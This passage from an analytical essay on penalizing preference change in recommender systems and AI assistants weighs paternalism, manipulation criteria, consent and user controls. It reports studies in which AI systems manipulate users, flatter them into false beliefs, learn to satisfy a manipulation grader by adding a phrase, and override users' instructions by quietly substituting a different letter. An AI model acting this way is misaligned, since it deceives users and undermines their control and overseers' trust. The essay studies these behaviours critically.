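Grossmann models each architect as maximizing a weighted sum of the architect's own preference and the other person's, and estimates that the architect's own preference gets about a third of the weight. Suppose an architect with this weight prefers the safe option and believes that a share $\pi$ of informed people would prefer the lottery. Imposing the lottery scores $\tfrac23\pi$, and imposing the safe option scores $\tfrac13+\tfrac23(1-\pi)$. This architect would impose the lottery only if $\pi$ is above 75 percent, whereas one who followed the majority would impose it above 50 percent.

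Other experiments reviewed by Grossmann found similar behavior. Sandro Ambuehl and colleagues (2021) found that people who restricted others' options tended to favor the options they preferred themselves, while leaving some room for choice. In a study by Björn Bartling and colleagues (2023), few Americans restricted other people's freedom of choice, although many provided information.

Engineers who set a penalty weight for millions of users have more data than students deciding about small sums, and colleagues may challenge their assumptions. But engineers seldom know what a user would want with full information, so they have to guess, and their own tastes may bias their guesses.

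### Preferences that change without a recommender

People's expressed preferences can also be unstable when no system is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 comparisons per session in up to five sessions, held up to three days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

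On average, 6 to 20 percent of a participant's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their usual answer, with higher rates for comparisons that involved more trade-offs. Two answers can differ from each other even more often. If someone gives their usual answer 90 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, two of their answers will differ 18 percent of the time. A designer who compared a user's first and latest choices could mistake this variation for a change in preference.

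Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed slightly less when more time had passed between sessions, with a correlation of −0.12. Relative to the median, 147 participants were more stable in both their answers and their models, and 153 were less stable in both. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The 153 less stable participants continued to use many features and kept changing how much each one counted. Their total change rose steeply over the sessions, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the measure is a running sum of squared changes, which cannot fall.

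The paper suggests that people may have come to use fewer features because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. An AI should perhaps ignore the change in the first case, but it should follow the change in the second. Both explanations fit the same choices, as in Bob and Diana's case, but here the choices come from real people. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as record their choices.

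Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable in both ways than for the group that was stable in both. In three of four tests, its predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more comparisons passed after training. A penalty based on such predictions might therefore be least accurate for the people whose preferences change most. The experiment lasted days, used hypothetical decisions and did not involve medical professionals, so it cannot show how much moral preferences change over years or in practice.

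### Whether leaving out the penalty is neutral

Designers who leave out the penalty are still deciding which preferences count. An ordinary long-horizon recommender scores each step by the user's preferences at that moment, so it gives full authority to every new preference, including those it helped create. Carroll and colleagues compare ignoring preference change to trying to make an algorithm fair by withholding information about race or sex. The system can still change users' preferences, and ignoring the change makes it harder to detect.

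The argument that influence is unavoidable is a good answer to anyone who thinks designers can stay neutral, but it doesn't support any particular penalty, because a designer could use it to defend any baseline. It also doesn't show that paternalism is unavoidable. Rizzo and Whitman point out that a legal default can follow existing custom without any attempt to improve people's choices. Similarly, a platform can show users the newest posts from accounts they follow. The order will influence them, but the platform doesn't have to decide which of their preferences are authentic.

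### Whom the penalty restricts

A stronger reply to the paternalism objection is that the penalty restricts a company's system, not its users. If a recommender can earn more by turning casual card players into gamblers, a penalty that removes this incentive doesn't stop the players from doing anything they have chosen to do. They didn't ask the company to change them, and they may not know that it could.

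Restricting a company can be paternalistic toward its customers. Gerald Dworkin's essay *Paternalism* (1972) gives the example of a ban on making cigarettes, which restricts manufacturers in order to protect smokers. Dworkin distinguishes this from a ban on pollution because smokers could avoid the harm by choosing not to smoke. By this test, limiting influence that users don't notice is more like controlling pollution, while withholding something they asked for is more like banning cigarettes.

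The 2022 formula makes no exception for requests. Suppose a woman who recently took up poker searches for a strategy video. The video is worth 0.9 to her now and nothing under her initial preferences or those she would have developed through natural drift, so with equal weights it scores 0.3. A video of card tricks is worth 0.4 to her under all three sets of preferences, so it scores 0.4 and ranks first. She is an adult who asked for something legal, and the platform has made it harder for her to get. If it did so for her own good and without her consent, this is paternalism, even though the penalty formally applies only to the company's system.

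How much this matters depends on how easily she can get around it. If the poker video is second in the list, she loses a few seconds. If she asks an AI assistant that gives only one answer, she may never learn that the video exists.

The designer might reply, perhaps correctly, that the recommender created her interest in poker, as it created Bob's interest in conspiracy videos, so her request is just a delayed effect of the company's influence. But to act on this, the designer must estimate what she would have wanted without the system and give that estimate more authority than her explicit request. Exempting all requests from the penalty would avoid this judgment, but a system could then escape the penalty by influencing users to ask for whatever earns it the most reward.

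## Penalizing only some ways of changing people

The 2022 penalty is the same whether the recommender taught the woman poker or tricked her into taking it up. A designer could instead penalize a system only when it changes people by deceiving them, covertly pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. Changing them through evidence, argument or practice would carry no penalty.

The proposal depends on separating manipulation from other influence. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe rational persuasion as influence that is open about its goals and offers facts and reasons a person can examine. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. In their account, deception is manipulation that deliberately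 causes false beliefs. Change through practice doesn't fit well as either rational persuasion or manipulation. For example, someone who comes to enjoy the piano by playing it hasn't weighed much evidence, but nobody has bypassed their reasoning.

### One taste, two routes

Suppose Omar, like the user in the two-item example, began with a taste only for cooking and now leans toward chess. He could have reached this same taste in two ways. In one, his video app offered a chess course, he practiced most evenings, and he slowly came to enjoy the game. In the other, the app detected that he opened it when he was lonely and falsely told him that friends were waiting for his next move, when he was playing against software.

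As in that example, adding each item's value under his initial taste makes cooking win, whether he learned from the course or the app lied to him. A penalty limited to manipulation adds that value only if the app lied, so cooking still wins in that case. If he learned from the course, chess wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

That last result is bad for Omar, who now likes chess but sees less of it because the app sent him false messages. The designer could instead penalize each false message as soon as the app sends it, and afterward let the app serve whatever he has come to like. This version needs no baseline, so it avoids the disputes about which earlier or hypothetical self should count. But the app may still gain more points from a false message than it loses. If Omar's chess habit earns it 0.2 points a day more than his old habits did, it recovers a one-time penalty of 10 points in fifty days. To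 prevent this, the designer must set the penalty above the total the app could gain from the message, or forbid false messages outright.

Either version answers much of the earlier criticism. An app could introduce a listener to opera or treat a fear of flying without being penalized for the new preferences. The designer could also treat Bob and Diana differently, since only Bob's new taste depends on misleading him.

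### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Nora Ammann gives the most developed philosophical case for judging a change in someone's values by how it comes about. In her 2023 workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others illegitimate, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes happen. She concludes that designers must avoid both causing illegitimate change and preventing legitimate change.

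Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution gets and uses its power. She likewise asks how a value change happened, not whether the new value is good. The new value is hard to judge directly because the change also alters the standard a person judges by.

She compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley starts with no opinion, and a recommender shows them jazz videos until they become obsessed.

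Ammann's criterion is *self-determination*, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether they can still slow it, stop it or change its course. Daniel could have stopped at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then undermined her ability to choose. Finley's case falls between these two. Nobody coerced Finley, but they didn't set out to like jazz, and a feed built for profit may encourage compulsive viewing that makes it harder to stop. Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees and that self-determination doesn't settle every case. She wants to test the criterion on parenting and education, where one person deliberately shapes another who can't easily leave.

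Her claim about obstruction is directly relevant to penalizing preference change. She argues that a society that arbitrarily stopped people from pursuing new values would restrict their freedom, even if it left their existing values alone. She draws on Mill's observation that people have often been wrong about what matters, which gives them reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

An AI can obstruct changes in a person's values without forbidding them. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of *value collapse*, in which people adopt a simple measure of something they care about and stop noticing what it leaves out. For example, students who concentrate on grades may lose sight of curiosity. Ammann imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant optimizes for a fixed list of values it thinks he already has, he becomes less likely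 to discover a new value. The initial-preference baseline is such a list, so by Ammann's standard, penalizing all preference change could cause the kind of harm the penalty is supposed to prevent.

A recommender doesn't necessarily wrong everyone it fails to introduce to jazz. No feed can offer everything, and Finley could have found jazz elsewhere. The charge of obstruction is stronger when a system works against a change someone is already pursuing, as when it buries the symphonies a music student is trying to learn to enjoy.

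Readers of an online version of Ammann's argument raised several objections. One doubted that value change is usually as serious as the cult example suggests, since people absorb the values of every new social group they join, mostly without harm. The same reader tried to find a rule for which changes to penalize but kept finding counterexamples. A rule against physically interfering with someone's brain would prohibit driving an iron rod through their skull, but it would also prohibit antidepressants. An exception for voluntary use would allow antidepressants, but a patient may not know that a drug will have a terrible effect on them. Requiring people to approve the predictable results in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Someone might willingly take a pill that makes them one percent more like a murderer in exchange for a million dollars, and each pill would make the next one easier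 to accept.

Another reader pointed out that some good changes can't be stopped halfway, just as it may be safer to finish crossing a hanging bridge than to stop in the middle. The reader suggested that an illegitimate change might still be acceptable if both the person now and a wiser version of that person would approve. Ammann took this seriously, but she doubted that each person has a single wiser version or that anyone could know what it would approve. She conceded that her criterion would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, but thought that abandoning it risked much worse. A third reader noted that powerful people have long shaped others' values for their own ends, for example by encouraging jingoism, and Ammann agreed. The values people hold when a system starts operating may therefore already be products of illegitimate change.

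### Criteria for manipulation

Ammann's criterion would be hard to turn into a training signal, because a system can rarely detect whether a person could still change course. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger look for criteria closer to a system's behavior. They organize possible definitions of manipulation around incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find difficulties with each.

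A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so improves its score in training. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives the example of a recommender that scores better when its users become more predictable. But a system may never learn to exploit such an incentive, and it can also change people by accident without having one.

*Intent* is meant to exclude accidents. Carroll, Chan and their co-authors propose that a system intends a behavior if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. This definition avoids the question of whether software has a mind, but inspecting a neural network for a plan is difficult. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that a system can also have an intention because its designer does, although this is less clear when the system acts independently.

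*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Many philosophers consider covertness essential to manipulation, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* points to guilt trips, which can work even when the victim sees what is happening. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* also calls covertness too strict a requirement. It describes "laundry list" theories, which count an influence as manipulation if it has some or all of several features, such as undermining autonomy or causing harm. A penalty on deception, pressure and exploitation relies on such a list, and a designer can't tell from the list alone whether a new tactic belongs on it.

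A reader of an essay by Ward, Everitt and colleagues doubted that a recommender could be trained to avoid covert influence, because almost any item might play on somebody's biases or emotions. What counted as covert would then depend on social norms. The reader preferred to define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's *Markov blanket*, a statistical boundary between a system and its surroundings. A respondent pointed out that a covert message reaches a person through the same senses as any other, so someone would still have to define the boundary in a way that distinguishes the two.

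Deciding whether a change is *harmful* requires judging what is good for the person, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, which manipulation always causes because it subverts someone's reasoning, from *outcome harm*, which it causes only if it succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A penalty based on process harm would apply to the messages that tricked Omar into playing chess even if the game did him good. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

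### A rule against increasing error

Kanwal and Tran propose a narrower test as one of their conditions on how preferences may evolve. It applies to every belief that helps to shape a person's preferences, and it requires that the expected error in each such belief does not increase:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t).$$

Here $b_t$ is the belief at time $t$ and $\mathcal{E}$ measures its distance from what the evidence supports. They limit the rule to factual error, not moral disagreement, and advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. A system may change preferences by correcting mistakes. They found in earlier research that students' preferences about education changed when the students learned that some of their theories about learning were wrong.

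A system can break the rule without saying anything false. Suppose a user thinks that a regular gambler has a 20 percent chance of finishing the year ahead, but the evidence supports an estimate of 5 percent. Measured as the squared difference, the user's error is 0.0225. An app then shows the user many true stories about people who won, and the user's estimate rises to 40 percent. The error is now 0.1225, so the app has broken the rule.

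The condition can also permit a lie. Suppose a smoker puts a health risk at 10 percent when the evidence supports 50 percent. An assistant exaggerates the risk, and the smoker now believes it is 80 percent. The squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.09, so the assistant has met the condition by deceiving someone. To prevent this, a designer would need a separate rule against saying false things.

The following cases show how far covertness and factual error diverge as tests.

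| Influence | Covert | Increases factual error |
|---|---|---|
| A false message that friends are waiting | Yes | Yes |
| True but one-sided stories about gamblers who won | Usually | Yes |
| An open guilt trip | No | Not necessarily |
| An exaggerated warning that brings a belief closer to the evidence | Yes | No |
| An honest mistake that misleads the user | No | Yes |

A designer could penalize anything that fails either test, but this would penalize the assistant for honest mistakes as well as tricks. It would still miss an app that openly exploits someone's loneliness without misleading them.

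### Whether anyone can detect the mechanism

Penalizing particular methods requires a way to recognize them during training, when nobody can interview the user about every exchange. Akbulut and colleagues tested how well visible signs of manipulation predict its effects. They ran nine studies on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants recorded an opinion and then either talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. The researchers gave some versions of the model a hidden goal, instructing some of these to use specific manipulative tactics and others not to deceive. Afterward, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, in one task by committing money.

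The model could change people's beliefs and behavior, and the results varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Penalizing a system for each use of these tactics might therefore make it look less manipulative without making it much less influential.

Measuring effects instead has the opposite weakness, since the size of a change doesn't show how it came about. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface that discloses manipulation to users, measures changes in belief. It cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday conversations about advice. But good evidence changes beliefs too, so a designer would need to observe both the tactic and the effect, and show that the tactic caused the effect.

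### Patterns in real assistant conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to find related patterns outside the laboratory. It analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs about reality, lead them to make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or get them to act against their values.

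A small language model first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which users had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also rated conditions that might make distortion more likely, such as vulnerability or emotional attachment to the assistant. Software grouped and summarized similar conversations to protect users' privacy. On a test set, over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" and "severe" count as a match.

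About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent) had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those on software development. The researchers estimate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs about reality.

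They also looked for signs that distortion had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to adopt false beliefs and act on them, and in 0.018 percent, users took actions that didn't fit their values. Some regretted sending messages the assistant had written, and a typical remark was "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments, but people seldom return to a chat to report one.

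The details are a problem for a penalty on deception and covert pressure. The assistant distorted reality most often by agreeing with what users already believed, and it rarely invented facts. Users nearly always asked for the moral verdicts they received, such as whether a partner was abusive, and many asked for complete scripts for personal messages. A system that tells people what they ask to hear puts little pressure on them, and much of its influence is open.

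User ratings wouldn't reliably correct the problem. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of positive ratings than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which often included regret. People may therefore approve of an influence they would object to if they recognized it. The comparison is limited because only some users leave ratings, a rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

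Sharma and colleagues then tested a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies a reward during training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those the model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Training on such a model would probably neither cause disempowering answers to these prompts nor eliminate them.

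The study covers one company's product and treats each conversation separately. It has no record of users' values before they began talking, so it mostly measures potential and can't measure preference change. Its authors warn that their classifiers make mistakes and that the rates are not precise. They also say that deferring to an assistant isn't always harmful, just as patients can reasonably defer to a doctor. The results show that a model can sort conversations by visible patterns at scale, but a designer who wanted to penalize a system for illegitimate influence would need to know much more about each user.

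### Ways around the list

Even with a perfect lie detector, an assistant could still steer people with true statements. Suppose ten equally good studies have tested a supplement, and three found a benefit. Each positive study doubles the odds that the supplement works, and each negative one halves them. A person who starts at even odds and hears about all ten should conclude that the chance it works is about 6 percent. If the assistant truthfully reports only the three positive studies and the person assumes they are typical, that estimate rises to about 89 percent.

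Facts may also be the most effective means of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite large 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, in which the amount or relevance of factual information explained much of how AI systems persuaded people. Kanwal and Tran's rule would catch the assistant that hid seven studies, provided the designer knew about them. It applies less clearly to a system that describes chess warmly and cooking drily without making any factual error.

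Penalizing one way of changing people also gives a system a reason to use the next best one. Suppose an app can earn 10 points by deceiving a user into a new habit and 7 by showing carefully selected true stories. If the designer penalizes deception by 8 points, it earns only 2, so the app switches to the stories and still changes the user. Some researchers have proposed objectives that give a system no credit for influence along chosen causal paths, but the designer still has to choose the paths.

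The app may also learn to satisfy the detector. Sharma and colleagues found that their grader sometimes rated identical advice differently when the assistant added a phrase such as "but you know best". A system trained against that grader could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

Small permitted influences can have a large total effect. If an app's honest recommendations turn a user's taste by a quarter of a degree a day, the taste moves about 91 degrees in a year, enough to replace an exclusive interest in cooking with one in chess. No single recommendation would look like manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* makes a similar point about platforms designed to keep people scrolling. An evening of scrolling may leave only a load of laundry undone, but over time a person can lose years. Sharma and colleagues add that people who act on distorted beliefs may end up in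 circumstances that reflect those beliefs, which makes it harder to notice what went wrong. A rule about methods would need to cover the accumulated effect as well as each step.

Choosing which methods to permit also requires a judgment about how people ought to change. Practice seems harmless in a chess course, but repetition can also give people a gambling habit or get them used to having very little. A charity's photograph of a hungry child appeals to emotion, but it may give a truer sense of a famine than statistics do. Parents shape children who can't yet evaluate an argument, and few people would call all of this manipulation.

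Designers who judge methods of changing people are still imposing values, but people may agree more about methods than about tastes. Someone who likes chess and someone who likes cooking can both object to being lied to. People are less likely to agree about pressure and emotion, where the same tactic can help one person and wear down another. One person learning Spanish may want an app that makes them feel guilty for missing a lesson, while another may delete the app for doing that.

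## Letting people choose or accept change

Under an opt-in design, the penalty on preference change applies by default, and users lift it for the changes they want. The Spanish learner who wants to feel guilty about missed lessons could tell the app so. This lets the user, rather than the designer, decide which changes are welcome.

### How a permission would work

The earlier user began with a taste only for cooking, (1, 0), and now leans toward chess, (0.6, 0.8). With her initial taste as the baseline, at a weight of 1, the cooking video scored 1.6 and the chess video 0.8. If she tells the app that she wants to get into chess, it can replace the chess part of her baseline with her current interest in chess and update that part as her interest grows. The baseline is then (1, 0.8), and the chess video scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, the same as the cooking video.

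Chess still doesn't win, because in this model her interest in cooking shrinks as her interest in chess grows, and she hasn't agreed to the loss. If she agrees to that too, the baseline becomes (0.6, 0.8) and chess wins by 1.6 to 1.2. The app therefore has to ask what she is willing to give up as well as what she wants to gain.

Withdrawing permission also requires a choice of baseline. If the app returns to her original baseline, cooking again scores higher, 1.6 to 0.8, which favors reversing the interest she has developed. If the app instead fixes the baseline at her taste on the day she withdraws permission, it stops encouraging her without pushing her back. She can ask separately for help in undoing the change.

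The app may also have to set aside what it learned while it had permission. Luo and colleagues found that the recommender on a Chinese video platform continued to treat users differently after the one-week bedtime campaign. The share of celebrity content in their recommendations rose most, by 1.1 and 1.7 percent, in two groups that had previously received a moderate amount of it.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose asking for users' consent before showing a recommendation that would change their preferences. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. They also propose showing users the preferences the recommender has inferred. If it has inferred a taste for 1970s musicals and the user disagrees, it can treat the times they watched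 one as an anomaly.

Asking for consent requires forecasting how each item would change the user, so it relies on the same uncertain estimates as the penalty. Users also cannot approve each video separately when a feed shows them hundreds in an evening. In practice, they have to consent to a whole kind of change without seeing the individual steps.

### Wanting to want something

Ashton and Franklin argue that a designer can't tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing people's meta-preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of these in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to have it, but records of the two addicts' drug use could look identical.

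The economist David George applied this idea to markets in *Preference Pollution* (2001). Companies profit from the desires people act on, whether or not people want to have those desires. A snack maker earns as much from a customer who hates her craving as from one who enjoys it. George argued that markets can therefore leave people with desires they would rather not have, even though every purchase is voluntary. An engagement score similarly counts use driven by unwanted desires the same as any other use.

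People who dislike one of their own tastes don't necessarily want to change it. Someone may be embarrassed to enjoy a television show but not want to stop enjoying it. Ashton and Franklin use the term *conative preferences* for preferences about what to want in the future. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. Only conative preferences give an opt-in system a direction for changing someone's tastes.

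It also isn't obvious that meta-preferences should override ordinary preferences. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so we need some further reason to think it represents what the person really wants. Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They add that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments and not in calm reflection. Suppose a user asks for less celebrity gossip but watches two hours of it every night. She may be failing to break a habit, or she may have asked for what she thought she ought to want. Her clicks don't show which is true, but an app could show her the record of what she watched and ask again.

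The dynamic-reward model can't represent such wishes directly because its reward functions evaluate the AI's actions, not the person's change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that people can rate these changes.

### Alice and the mast

People can also permit a system to resist their later preferences. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

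Jon Elster analyzed this kind of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship toward them. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, the crew respect his earlier wishes by refusing to release him.

Ulysses knew what would make him beg and when the danger would pass. Alice set no end date for her instruction and didn't say what would count as a good reason to cancel it. She could type the same request to cancel it in three different cases. She might be hungry after a bad day, which is exactly the situation she was preparing for. Her doctor might have told her that the health problem is gone. Or the assistant might have spent months soothing her worries.

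A more carefully written instruction would help with some of these. If cancellation took effect only after two days, a craving would usually pass by then, while good news from the doctor would still count. British gamblers can use a similar scheme, Gamstop, to bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't end the ban early. A delay wouldn't protect Alice from months of soothing, because she would still want the food after two days. For that, she would need someone other than the assistant, such as a friend or her doctor, to confirm the cancellation.

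### When users reverse direction

An assistant may also resist a change of direction when nobody has asked it to. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without permission. The assistant's picture of the user becomes entrenched, and that picture may not match any preference the user ever had.

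Under this definition, whether an assistant locks someone in depends on whether the person permitted it. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture and told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Alice's assistant can likewise refuse her fast food without locking her in, at least while her instruction stands. The definition doesn't determine when a later request from her should end that instruction.

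Yang tested six language models in conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee. After ten rounds, the executive asked for a letter or announcement that contradicted the position the conversation had reached. The models wrote it in 197 of 270 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4 of 45 and GPT-5.5 in all 45. In a test without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could still access wrote all 130 requested texts, so the earlier conversation explains why models did not always write the text in the main test. Of the 197 texts, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, such as an added apology.

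In another scenario, a founder talked through plans to take a company public, decided to keep it private and asked for an email to the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out that decision. Another 36 included an email but presented the decision as a pause or delay. Newer models may behave differently, and the users in these tests gave no reason for changing their minds.

An experiment with 360 people in the United States measured the effect on users. Participants used an assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, to write a letter supporting a fictional startup. After another investor pulled out, they chose to withdraw their own investment and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

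| Assistant's response | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| Asked whether to give its view first | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Substituted a letter suspending the investment | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Asking permission reduced completion about as much as open resistance did, so opt-in designs that rely on frequent questions risk the same effect. Yang recommends saving such questions for decisions where the stakes are high enough. But an unsent letter isn't always a failure, since many participants may not have been sure about withdrawing. Even when the assistant simply complied, 43 percent ended up saying they preferred to suspend the investment.

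The substituted letter undermined people's control more. Participants rated that assistant as no more inclined to question them than the one that complied. Of the 45 who sent its letter, 11 later said they wanted to cancel. An assistant with permission to change someone should therefore still disclose each time it departs from what that person asks for. The experiment used one imaginary investment, so it can't show how people would revise long-standing instructions about their own lives.

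### Agreeing to something unfamiliar

Consent normally requires some idea of what one is agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can have this idea before making some of life's largest choices. People often choose by imagining what each option would be like for them and comparing the results. This method fails when an experience is unlike any they have had. If the experience would also change what they care about, they face the further problem of not knowing which preferences to judge it by.

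Paul's imaginary example is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they love it, but they also say that a human can't understand what it is like. Her main real example is having a first child. She suggests that people facing such a choice should ask whether they want to discover what their new life and preferences would be, because they can't compare how good the two lives would feel.

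Critics answer that people can rely on evidence about others. If most people with lives like yours are glad they had children, you have reason to expect that you would be too. Paul replies that an average doesn't tell you what the experience would be like for you, and that deciding by averages means giving up your own perspective on your future. In the vampire case, the friends' reports are also suspect because the change may have produced their approval.

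Most changes a feed could offer are much smaller. A listener can sample opera before asking for more of it, even if she can't yet hear what an experienced listener hears. Paul's argument is a bigger problem for an assistant that offers to spend a year making someone more religious or less ambitious. The user can't try this for an evening, and a trial long enough to be informative might change the standards they use to judge it.

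Consent still has some value. In another of Paul's examples, a person deaf from birth considers a cochlear implant without knowing what hearing is like. Before agreeing, they can still understand the method, the risks, how other people have fared and whether they will be able to stop. A user could know the same things about an assistant's program. Their agreement would then give the assistant permission to proceed, but it would be poor evidence that the result will be good for them.

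Paul's argument also supports putting expiry dates on permissions. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they accept that an experience such as chronic illness can change meta-preferences. A permission someone gave before falling ill may no longer reflect what they want.

### Influence before consent, and silence

A system can shape the consent it relies on. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender bound by users' meta-preferences could try to change the meta-preferences instead. Suppose an app gains 3 extra points a month from each user who agrees to see more betting content. If showing a user glamorous stories about gamblers wins that agreement but loses the app 5 points in engagement, the app comes out ahead in the second month. The opt-in therefore gives the app an incentive to manipulate whether users give permission, rather than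 their taste for betting content.

A designer could train the system so that it gets no credit for rewards it gains by influencing users' permissions. People who don't profit from the answer could write the questions. It would still be hard to decide when to ask. New users haven't yet been influenced by the app but don't know what it offers, and as they use it and learn more, it has more time to influence them.

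The opposite problem is that many people will never answer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's estimates suggest that if half of people would choose to be open to change when neither setting is the default, roughly 42 percent would choose it when the penalty is the default and 59 percent when openness is. Their participants all had to answer a questionnaire, but users of an app can ignore its settings for years, so the real gap is probably wider.

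The penalty still applies to anyone who doesn't opt in, with the baseline and weight the designer chose. If only 2 percent of users opt in, the objection that the penalty preserves the status quo still applies fully to the other 98 percent. Making everyone choose when they sign up would remove the default, but that is when they know least about the system.

### Controls on real platforms

Existing controls mostly let people say what they want to see rather than how they want to change. They are still the best available evidence on whether people use such settings and whether the settings work.

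European law already requires platforms to give users some choice. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. If a platform offers several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the interface that shows the ranked content. Article 38 requires platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. Neither article mentions preference change, and a platform can keep its personalized feed as the default.

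A choice is worth little if it doesn't last. When Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram chose a feed without profiling, the apps later returned them to the personalized one. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had to preserve their choice.

User controls can also be weak. A 2022 Mozilla Foundation audit of YouTube, based on data from more than 20,000 volunteers, found that the most effective button, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43 percent of unwanted recommendations. "Dislike" prevented 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. A user who tried to withdraw permission with one of these buttons would still get most of the unwanted recommendations.

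Newer controls let users name topics. TikTok introduced sliders for broad topics in 2025, and in December of that year Instagram began showing some users the interests it had inferred from their viewing of short videos, so that they could ask for more or less of each. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a Meta system in which people type, speak or tap suggested reasons for liking or disliking a post. A language model turns these requests into an editable profile. The feed then ranks each item by

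$$s = \alpha\,a + (1-\alpha)\,e,$$

where $a$ is how well the item fits the profile, $e$ is predicted engagement and $\alpha$ sets how much the user's stated wishes count. The system removes items whose fit falls below a threshold, however engaging they might be.

The company still chooses $\alpha$. The system also adds related interests to the profile, so a request for cooking videos might lead to diet videos that the user never asked for. If the user were giving permission to change their preferences, such additions would extend that permission without asking them.

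Xu and colleagues report that the full system improved the relevance of the feed and how users felt about it. About 76 percent of interactions were taps on the suggested reasons, the easiest control to use, but these taps alone produced no significant improvement in feed quality. This figure is a share of interactions, so it doesn't show what proportion of all users tried the system.

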